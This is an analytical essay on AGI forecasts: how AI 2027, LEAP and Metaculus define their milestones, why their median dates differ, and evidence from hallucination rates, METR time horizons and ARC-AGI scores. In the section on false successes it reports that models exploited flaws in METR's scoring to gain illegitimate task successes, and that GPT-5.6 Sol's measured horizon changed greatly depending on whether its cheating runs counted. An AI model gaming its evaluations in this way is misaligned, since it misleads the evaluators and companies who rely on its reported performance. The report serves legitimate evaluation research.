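LEAP's experts and Metaculus users were predicting two different events, and neither was the one AI 2027 calls AGI. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things people may mean by an AI timeline, including the first AI with some particular ability, the moment AI takes over AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. One person could give a different year for each without contradiction.

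### The definitions side by side

| Event | Who forecasts it | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | AI 2027 authors in 2025, FutureSearch | AI matches a company's coders with 30 copies of each, all working 30 times as fast |
| Automated coder | AI 2027 authors since December 2025 | AI can replace the company's coders as they are |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI 2027 authors | A company would choose AI over the world's best researchers working without it |
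| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI 2027 authors | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | One system passes a conversation test, a language test and a school mathematics test, and learns an old video game |
| General AI | Metaculus | One system passes a harder conversation test and tests of knowledge and programming, and can control a robot |
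| AGI | LEAP | Most panelists agree that an affordable AI on the market beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |

The two coding milestones are easy to confuse. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, at first took the automated coder for the harder one, because he thought a superhuman coder needed its thirty fast copies just to equal the existing staff. Lifland explained that the superhuman coder is compared with a multiplied human staff. For both milestones, the humans in the comparison work without AI. Lifland added that people would still be useful after the automated coder arrives, although the company could manage without them.

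The AI Futures Project now uses "AGI" to mean top-expert-dominating AI, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also describe it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as AI that can automate all white-collar work. That sounds easier to achieve, because a company could automate its accounts department with an AI only as good as its accountants. Superintelligence is a further step, and Lifland requires it to lead the best human by twice as much as the best human leads the median human.

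LEAP's definition of AGI requires less skill than AI 2027's. An AI that beats nine out of ten tax lawyers but loses to the best one could count as AGI under LEAP's definition but not under AI 2027's. LEAP also allows the AI to fail at up to a tenth of the useful tasks in each occupation. However, a footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives another definition, the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is close to top-expert-dominating AI.

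LEAP's other requirements push its AGI date later. The system must be for sale, so a model that a company uses only internally does not count. It must also cost at most five times as much as the human labor it replaces. If an AI can do the work at fifty times the cost of human labor, and prices fall tenfold a year, as FutureSearch assumed, the cost requirement adds a year.

The Metaculus events are harder to compare with the others. The general system needs robotic skills, which neither LEAP nor AI 2027 requires, but it does not have to do a job. An AI could pass all the tests and still be unable to run a six-month project. The Metaculus system could therefore arrive before or after top-expert-dominating AI, depending on whether robotics or long projects prove harder.

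### Dates with conditions attached

The LEAP superforecasters' median of 2047 assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which they thought 80% likely. The overall chance by 2047 is therefore about

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

or 40%. To reach an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to rise to 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. For the experts, that happens about seven years after their conditional median. If the superforecasters' distribution has a similar shape, their overall median is in the mid-2050s.

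The 40% is approximate because it multiplies the medians of two questions. Treating 2047 as a 50% chance is not the problem. As AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* points out, taking the median across forecasters gives the same result for years as for probabilities. But the panelist in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other, as in this invented panel of three:

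| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2047, if so | Overall chance by 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 24% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median panelist's overall chance is 24%. Other combinations of answers would put that chance above 40%. Multiplying the medians is exact when the panelists rank in the same order on both questions. The real panel probably comes fairly close to that, since people who doubt that AGI will arrive this century are likely to expect it late if it does.

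The AI 2027 authors attach different conditions to their dates. In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic excluded catastrophes, supply disruptions and deliberate slowdowns. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gave dates for a world that goes as fast as is technically feasible. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues assumed only that there would be no substantial deliberate slowdown. On a literal reading, a war that cut off the supply of Taiwanese chips would void the April 2025 forecast but count against the November 2026 one.

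Metaculus users and LEAP panelists have to allow for all such events in their dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2030 if nothing interrupts progress, and a 30% chance that a war, a crash or a treaty will prevent it. Their overall chance is 0.7 × 60%, or 42%. Their median date is therefore before the end of 2030 if they assume no interruption, as AI 2027 does, and after it if they allow for one.

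This difference also affects how people can judge the forecasts later. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies paused and no superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, that would not show the forecast was wrong, because its condition would not have held, but a Metaculus user who had bet on 2027 would lose points.

FutureSearch's objection about OpenAI's interest in consumer revenue also no longer applies under the August condition. That interest is a reason to expect a later date in the real world, but not in one where AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

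### Predicting what a panel will say

LEAP counts AGI as having arrived only when most of its panelists say it has. If they took three years to recognize it, LEAP's date would be three years too late as a forecast of when the technology arrives.

In 2025 titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized how the Forecasting Research Institute had reported a different LEAP question, about progress by 2030. The institute had written that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress. But the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress, so the 23% was a predicted share of votes. That can be very different from a probability, since someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

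titotal also worked out how far a forecast of the panel's verdict can be from a forecast of progress. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks that the panel would recognize it 90% of the time, and would wrongly declare it 20% of the time if progress were slower. The chance that the panel declares rapid progress is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36.

The expert's honest answer about the panel is 36%, thirteen points above their own estimate for the world.

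It is unclear which question the panelists thought they were answering. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what the survey was asking for. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading it. A commenter on the same post pointed out that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, while Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable, general household robot until 2032. Panelists who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario had no lower option to choose.

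The institute corrected the wording in three places, and the text now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended asking about the panel, arguing that researchers can score such answers and that a stubborn expert can still usefully predict what their peers will say. He also said that the report's main findings rested on other evidence as well. titotal accepted that the error did not invalidate the rest of the report, but would have asked experts for their own probability and added a second question that could be scored.

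The criticism applies only partly to the AGI forecast. LEAP's AGI question asked for the probability that a majority will agree, so the answer is a probability, not a vote share. It still depends on the forecaster's beliefs about both AI and the panel.

### Why medians overstate the wait

LEAP's experts forecast AGI twenty years later than eight-hour software tasks, but they do not necessarily expect a twenty-year gap between the two. Lifland explained on AXRP how this can happen, using his own forecasts from early 2026. His median date for top-expert-dominating AI was three years after his median date for the automated coder, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. He attributed the difference to adding two distributions with long tails.

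A small invented example shows the effect. Automated coding arrives in 2028, 2030 or 2036, each with a one-in-three chance. Top-expert-dominating AI follows in the same year, one year later or five years later, also with equal chances:

| Automated coding | Same year | One year later | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2028 | 2029 | 2033 |
| 2030 | 2030 | 2031 | 2035 |
| 2036 | 2036 | 2037 | 2041 |

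The nine dates are equally likely, and their median is 2033. The medians for the two events are therefore three years apart, although the median wait is one year. This is because a late start or a long wait can delay the second event by many years, while an early start or a short wait can bring it forward only a little.

The effect depends on the two delays being at least partly independent. If a late start always went with a long wait, the only possible dates would be 2028, 2031 and 2041, and the medians would be one year apart. Lifland expects the delays to be closely linked, because if coding is easy to automate, the rest of AI research probably is too. The gap between his medians is still longer than his typical wait.

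If the same proportion held for LEAP, the experts' typical wait between eight-hour tasks and AGI would be about eight years instead of twenty. Nobody has published the panelists' estimates of the wait, so this is only a rough guide to how misleading the medians could be. Eight years is still much longer than the nine months AI 2027 puts between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, even though superintelligence is much harder to reach than LEAP's AGI.

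### How much of the difference survives

In April 2025, FutureSearch and Lifland both forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, using the same definition and the same exclusions, so none of the three-year gap between their forecasts comes from forecasting different events.

It is hard to tell whether Metaculus forecasters and Lifland disagreed. In July 2026 the Metaculus median for general AI was October 2032, while Lifland's median for top-expert-dominating AI had been around 2033 since April. These dates are close, but the Metaculus forecast is for passing a set of tests that includes robotics, and Lifland's is for AI that covers nearly all mental work. If they had forecast the same event, their dates might have been several years apart in either direction.

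The comparison with LEAP is clearer because its AGI and top-expert-dominating AI are both about doing professional work. The experts' median of 2050 was about seventeen years after Lifland's. The corrections below use generous guesses for the two that would narrow the gap:

| Correction | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Include the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century | About 7 years wider |
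| Add possible wars, crashes and slowdowns to Lifland's date | Perhaps 5 years narrower |
| Remove the time for release, lower prices and recognition from LEAP's date | Perhaps 3 years narrower |
| Raise LEAP's bar from strong professionals to top experts | Wider, by an unknown amount |

Differences in definitions and conditions explain almost none of the gap, which is still at least sixteen years after accounting for both. The authors moved their dates much earlier in November 2026, but LEAP's panelists had answered in April and May. Some of the larger gap since then comes from evidence the panelists had not seen.

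LEAP's experts give a late date for AGI, but many of them seem to expect AI to transform society before it can beat strong professionals in every office job. Murphy and colleagues reported that in the panel's first surveys, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average expert in the 2026 survey gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact will be at least comparable to that of agriculture. The experts' medians imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, though an average and a median are not strictly comparable.

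## How far hallucination and unreliability have persisted

To reach any of these milestones, an AI has to get through long tasks without a ruinous mistake. An agent that makes a mistake on a share *e* of its steps and repairs a share *c* of those mistakes gets through *n* steps with probability

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ.

The table keeps *e* at 1% and changes only how many mistakes the agent catches:

| Mistakes caught | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps | Longest task with 80% success |
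|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | 22 steps |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% | 44 steps |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 37% | 223 steps |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% | 2,231 steps |

Halving an agent's uncaught mistakes doubles the length of task it can do at a given success rate. Marcus doubts that language models can learn to catch their own errors, while Lifland expects them to learn this from more training on long tasks. If Lifland is right, the length of task that AI can complete reliably should keep doubling.

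### Measured hallucination rates

A hallucination is harder to catch than most mistakes because it reads like a true statement. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models it released in April 2025, on two sets of questions and published the results in their system card. SimpleQA has about four thousand short factual questions, which its designers chose to be hard, and PersonQA asks about publicly known facts about people. Both models hallucinated more than o1, an earlier reasoning model:

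| Model | SimpleQA, false answers | PersonQA, correct answers | PersonQA, false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 44% | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 51% | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 79% | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more true claims and more false ones. On PersonQA, the older o1 gave neither a correct nor a false answer to 37% of the questions, compared with 8% for o3.

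In September 2025 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, offered an explanation for hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, and a model that has seen such a fact only once cannot reliably tell it from a plausible alternative. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

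Later training could teach the model to say that it does not know. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for admitting ignorance, so a guess with even a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. Companies compete on these benchmarks, so they reward guessing. The researchers proposed telling the model how confident it must be to answer and subtracting points for errors. With a penalty of nine points for each wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

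OpenAI illustrated the argument by comparing o4-mini with a small version of GPT-5 on SimpleQA. They answered about the same share of questions correctly, 24% and 22%. But o4-mini was wrong 75% of the time and almost never declined to answer, while the GPT-5 model was wrong 26% of the time and declined 52% of the time. Companies can therefore cut hallucinations by two-thirds without giving a model more knowledge, which is evidence against the view that the problem is built into language models. A model that recognizes when it does not know a fact is also more useful as an agent, because it can look the fact up. Still, more than half of the answers the GPT-5 model gave were false.

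### Two time horizons for the same model

METR's time horizons measure reliability at work rather than at recalling facts. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. For each model METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a person needs, and reads both horizons off the curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026:

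| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

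Opus 4.6 looks like an exception. Its 50% horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, but its 80% horizon was almost the same. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x/year* found this odd because the two horizons had historically moved together. The uncertainty is large enough to explain it, since METR's 95% interval for the model's 50% horizon runs from about 5 to 61 hours. The ratio between the two horizons returned to its usual size with Mythos Preview. The 80% horizon has therefore grown about as fast as the 50% horizon, but it is still shorter.

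If mistakes occurred at random on every task, as in the arithmetic above, the 50% horizon would be only about three times the 80% horizon. The larger ratios suggest that some tasks are much harder for a model than others of the same length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again helps only with that last group.

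Marcus complained that METR publishes no horizons at 95% or 99%. METR's reason is that measuring 99% would take many more tasks, and very short ones, for which human times are hard to pin down. It expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. Extending its curve for Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of their size:

| Success rate | Horizon of Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4 hours |
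| 80% | 3.1 hours |
| 95% | about 27 minutes |
| 99% | about 3½ minutes |

The last two rows assume that the curve keeps its shape far from where METR has good data. If it does, the 99% horizon is about 1/300 of the 50% horizon, a gap of a little over eight doublings. At METR's current doubling time of 129 days, a model would do 17-hour tasks with 99% reliability almost three years after Mythos Preview did them half the time. *Where's my ten minute AGI* supports the general point, estimating that requiring high reliability shrinks a one-hour horizon more than tenfold.

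Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best 80% horizons were still within this range in August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 25 minutes, so part of the earlier growth required relatively little improvement in ability. The increase since then, to about three hours, is better evidence of progress.

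### False successes and the November update

Models sometimes get credit for tasks they have not done. In a May 2026 report, METR found that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, for example because the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring. In June, METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting cheating as failure gave about 11 hours, leaving out the cheating runs gave 71, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. The lowest estimate is the most useful for a company deciding what work to hand over, since the company cannot use results obtained by cheating.

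METR's suite also had too few long tasks, with only 5 of its 228 taking people 16 hours or more. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Nikola Jurkovic, who had co-written the technical paper behind AI 2027's dates, was a contributor. The team added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review.

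Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when a task called for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long argued that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The results support FutureSearch's view that work without ready-made tests is a large remaining obstacle, since designing an evaluation is ordinary work for an AI researcher and no computer can grade the result.

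### Ramez Naam's comparison with real work

The same day, technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that even METR's 80% horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do on the job. He compared three kinds of estimate with records of how staff at AI companies use AI.

He started with METR's chart, on which the 80% horizon rises from a few seconds in 2020 to 4 hours for Mythos Preview, though METR's data file lists 3.1. The second kind of evidence is estimates for newer models that METR has not measured. Forecasters extend the chart with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, because a gain of about five points on the index has corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the strongest models could complete tasks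 of 30 to 40 hours. The third was a chart from AI 2027's fast scenario, in which AI by late 2026 handles tasks that take people months.

OpenAI and Google have both published how often their AI succeeds on real internal research tasks of various lengths. From these data, Naam estimated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and faults in the software tools. By his estimate, the extended METR trend overstates these task lengths 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google, and the original AI 2027 scenario overstates them more than 100-fold.

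He blamed the selection of tasks. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can score, which leaves out much of the messiness of a real job. He did not fault the forecasters, who had no workplace data when they made their predictions, and he noted that AI 2027 had warned that such a gap might exist.

A hundredfold gap in length is about seven doublings, so on its own it would only delay the forecasts by about two and a half years at METR's current rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the METR trend or AI 2027 implied.

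OpenAI's publications allow a partial check. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described using an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' requests and to group those requests by how long a person would need. In November a follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, gave new success rates for March and October. The last two rows below come from fitting the same kind of curve that METR uses to those rates, taking the middle of each range as the task length:

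| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's four. The 80% horizon barely moves, which fits Naam's claim, and October's value happens to match his adjusted figure. The bottom row is shaky, however, because it extends a line through two points to lengths far below the shortest tasks in the data. In the published numbers themselves, success on long tasks rose quickly, but agents still failed most of the time. Naam's claim that real performance falls far short of the benchmarks is well supported, but his claim about slow growth depends a lot on using 80% rather than 50%.

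The growth figures may also be too low, because researchers change what they ask for. OpenAI reported that its staff gave agents longer and more high-level work as the year went on. If people give a better agent vaguer and harder four-hour tasks, its success rate can stay flat while its ability improves. If the classifier misjudged success or task length, that would also affect the figures, in an unknown direction. OpenAI left tasks with an uncertain outcome out of its September results.

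Part of the 33-fold gap comes from how METR times its tasks. Its contractors are new to the code, while an OpenAI researcher already knows it and may finish far sooner. Naam wrote that METR estimated this effect at as much as tenfold. If all of it applies, benchmarks overstate real horizons by a further three- or fourfold, or about two doublings. This adjustment doesn't reduce the gap for an AI company, though, because the AI would be replacing people who know the code.

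Lifland had allowed for a gap of this size. He thought a superhuman coder needs a ten-year horizon on METR's tasks, which becomes three or four months of real work when divided by Naam's ratios. By the same calculation, Jurkovic's month and a half becomes about one working day. So Naam's data are a strong objection to Jurkovic's assumption but a weak one to Lifland's, as long as the ratio stays roughly constant. If it keeps growing, a ten-year horizon would not be enough either.

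AI 2027's fast scenario also overestimated progress on METR's own tasks. After GPT-5's release, a commenter on a post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. The best model released by then, GPT-5.2, reached 66 minutes. Naam's hundredfold gap is therefore partly due to a forecast that was too high even for METR's tasks, and partly due to those tasks overstating how well models do real work.

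Naam used little data from Anthropic, which had published less than OpenAI, and called its secrecy irresponsible. His comparison therefore largely leaves out a company where AI may already be speeding up research considerably. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

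Richard Hanania, a political commentator who regards AI as a normal technology, discussed Naam's chart in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*. When a critic told him that rapid growth on METR's chart, the Epoch index and RE-Bench pointed to very short timelines, he answered that Naam's article showed how such graphs can mislead. That is a fair warning against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of a job. But agents' success on four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI nearly tripled in seven months, which is evidence of rapid improvement on real work too.

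### Whether 80% is enough

Lifland, of the AI 2027 team, had argued about the 80% standard in 2025 with Philip, the host of AI Explained. Lifland said the forecast allowed for the gaps between benchmarks and real work, and Philip replied that 80% reliability was far too low for fully autonomous work. In the rest of his reply, which the team quotes in its post on reactions to *AI 2027*, Philip wrote that he had read the forecast, but that it ignored two of his four concerns and assumed that a third, an interruption to funding or computing power, would not happen. He also thought that benchmarks contain too many tasks where errors do little harm, such as suggesting code or writing poems.

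Lifland was right that the forecast included gaps, but none of its named gaps covers reliability above 80%. The time-horizon gap ends with month-long projects at 80% success, so any further improvement would have to come under "Other", for which Lifland's median was five and a half months. On the extended curve for Mythos Preview, going from 80% to 99% takes nearly six doublings, or about two years at METR's current rate. If a superhuman coder needed 99% reliability on month-long projects, Lifland's forecast would be roughly a year and a half too early, though less if AI were already speeding up research.

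But Philip's standard is probably too strict for coding. The milestone requires AI to match the best human engineers, who also abandon projects and ship bugs. A software company can also test a program before relying on it. His own example was a cyberattack launched without human approval, where a single failure could start a war.

### When people or other AIs check the work

An unreliable agent can still save time if checking its work is much quicker than doing the work. Suppose that a task takes a researcher three hours, and that explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. The researcher notices nine failures in ten and then does the task herself:

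| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time | Speed-up | Wrong results among those she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 hours | 1.2 times | 23% |
| 46% | 2.0 hours | 1.5 times | 11% |
| 80% | 1.0 hour | 2.9 times | 2% |
| 99% | 0.5 hours | 5.7 times | 0.1% |

At October's success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, the agent makes the researcher about one and a half times as fast, but one in nine accepted results is wrong. A wrong result that nobody notices can waste more time than the agent saved, especially if other experiments build on it. Raising the success rate from 80% to 99% nearly doubles the speed-up, but even a perfect agent makes her only six times as fast, because she still spends half an hour on each task.

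Researchers seem to find imperfect agents worth using. In OpenAI's November survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months, or, in a separate question, 40% of the team's staff. These answers may exaggerate the benefit, since people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's assessment of Anthropic found that progress there was about twice as fast as before, mainly because AI was assisting people rather than working alone. Early speed-ups therefore do not require the reliability that Philip and Marcus ask for.

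Agents also help more with some jobs than others. At OpenAI, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. In the six months covered by the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

At the scale of AI 2027's superhuman coder, humans could not check all the agents' work, so other AIs would have to do almost all the checking. That milestone gives each engineer thirty agents, each working thirty times as fast as a human, which together do 900 days of work per day. If the agents work on day-long tasks and fail at one in five, each engineer would have to check 900 results a day to find the 180 failures. At 99% reliability there would be only nine failures, but finding them would still mean checking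 all 900 results.

Automatic tests make it feasible for AIs to check much of the coding work. It is harder to see how AIs could check the choice of an experiment or the interpretation of its results. A second copy of the same model may share the first one's blind spots, as GPT-5's consistent failures on a third of its tasks suggest. AI checkers would also need the judgment that models lacked in METR's November tests, where they could not design a useful evaluation or grade arguments as well as people.

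## What recent models show about the limits of scaling

Unreliable agents are a temporary problem if the models inside them keep improving. In 2025 many skeptics thought the improvement was coming to an end, so agents would still be making the same mistakes years later. Companies have released dozens of models since then, and several tests measure how well models solve unfamiliar problems, an ability that skeptics thought larger models would not gain.

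### The wall of 2025

Until 2024, companies improved language models mainly by pretraining larger networks to predict more text. In February 2025, Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that this "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI, despite around half a trillion dollars invested on the premise that it would. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released later that month, seemed to support him. It was the company's largest model at the time, but it did worse than smaller reasoning models on many mathematics and programming tests.

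GPT-5 followed in August. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted it as being like talking to an expert with a PhD, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is here and Gary Marcus is not impressed*. In *GPT-5*, Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He thought even worse news for the industry was a new research paper, which suggested that models' written reasoning breaks down on problems unlike their training data. In *GPT-5 hot take*, he wrote that "AGI 2027" seemed "more and more remote by the day". An article in The Conversation, *GPT-5 has AI just plateaued* (2025), raised the possibility that companies might stop building ever more complicated models.

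The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, found GPT-5 marginally better than earlier models for some uses and worse for others. He went further than Marcus's complaint about pretraining and also questioned post-training, the further training that teaches a model to reason and do tasks. Companies were relying on it by then, but Newport thought it was not strengthening models as much as scaling once had. He compared post-training to souping up a Camry, which will never turn into a Ferrari, in a passage that Marcus quoted with delight in *OpenAI's Waterloo?*

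Newport's version was the more serious objection to AI 2027. If pretraining alone had stalled, companies could still have improved their models in other ways. The scenario's Agent-2 gets most of its new skills from reinforcement learning on long tasks, a form of post-training, so if post-training was also weak, Agent-2 would be little better than Agent-1.

The evidence for that was thin, though, because it came largely from reactions to one product. OpenAI had released the reasoning model o3 only four months before GPT-5, so many users expected two years' worth of progress but were seeing only four months' worth. Newport also mentioned that more than 4,000 people had petitioned OpenAI to bring back an older model, GPT-4o, but they may just have preferred its manner.

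### Scores on unfamiliar problems

ARC Prize runs a series of tests that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of colored grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on simple ideas such as objects and counting, so a model gains little from having read more text.

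This first test is the skeptics' best evidence about pretraining. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, despite a huge increase in computing power. OpenAI's o3 scored 76% in December 2024. ARC Prize described o3's ability to adapt to new tasks as unlike anything in earlier GPT models. OpenAI had trained o3 on the published practice puzzles, which probably helped, but the test used different puzzles.

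*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) kept the grids but made the reasoning harder, for example by requiring several rules in sequence. The best AI systems scored about 3% in May 2025, while at least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle. ARC Prize reports scores only on puzzles it has not published, which makes memorizing the answers difficult. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, had reached 89%, and in September GPT-6 reached 95%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

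ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to learn the controls and the goal by experimenting, then plan how to reach the goal. The score depends on how many actions they need compared with people, so solving a level by trying everything earns little. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% that spring.

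Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems by professional mathematicians, each with a definite answer that a computer can check. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set with 43 problems in Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name solved 42 of these, or 98%. The two scores come from different sets, but the corrections do not explain the rise. If Tier 4 had the same share of faulty problems as FrontierMath overall, the July 2025 model would have scored below 50% even if it had been right on every faulty problem.

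| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 76% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (best systems, May 2025) | 95% (GPT-6, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard conditions | Under 1% (best models, March 2026) | 63% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025, original set) | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, corrected set) |

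Models took more than five years to go from nothing to a good score on the first ARC test, about sixteen months on the second and six months on the third. If the field were close to a ceiling, each harder test would have taken longer than the last.

### How much the surrounding software contributed

Skeptics answer that the models had help. A model playing ARC-AGI-3 needs a harness, the software that shows it the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately plain and gives every company's model the same conditions. After its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in July, OpenAI investigated and reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters,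 the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

OpenAI reran the public games with software that kept the model's reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would have scored 48%. ARC Prize replied that it used the same plain setup for everyone to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

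In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways and published the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Model | Games | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unpublished | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unpublished | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out this mistake after making it too. On the standard harness, the new model gained 55 points in less than two months, and better memory added another 37. The headlines therefore exaggerated the model's improvement, but the 55-point gain was still the largest that ARC Prize had recorded on the test.

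The software's functions were also limited. On the standard harness, Astra could leave itself notes but couldn't run code or use a search engine. The better harness kept a fuller record of what Astra had already seen and thought, but gave it no new information about the games. Long deliberation doesn't seem to explain the result either, since Astra still scored 96.7% on the better harness with its reasoning effort set to none.

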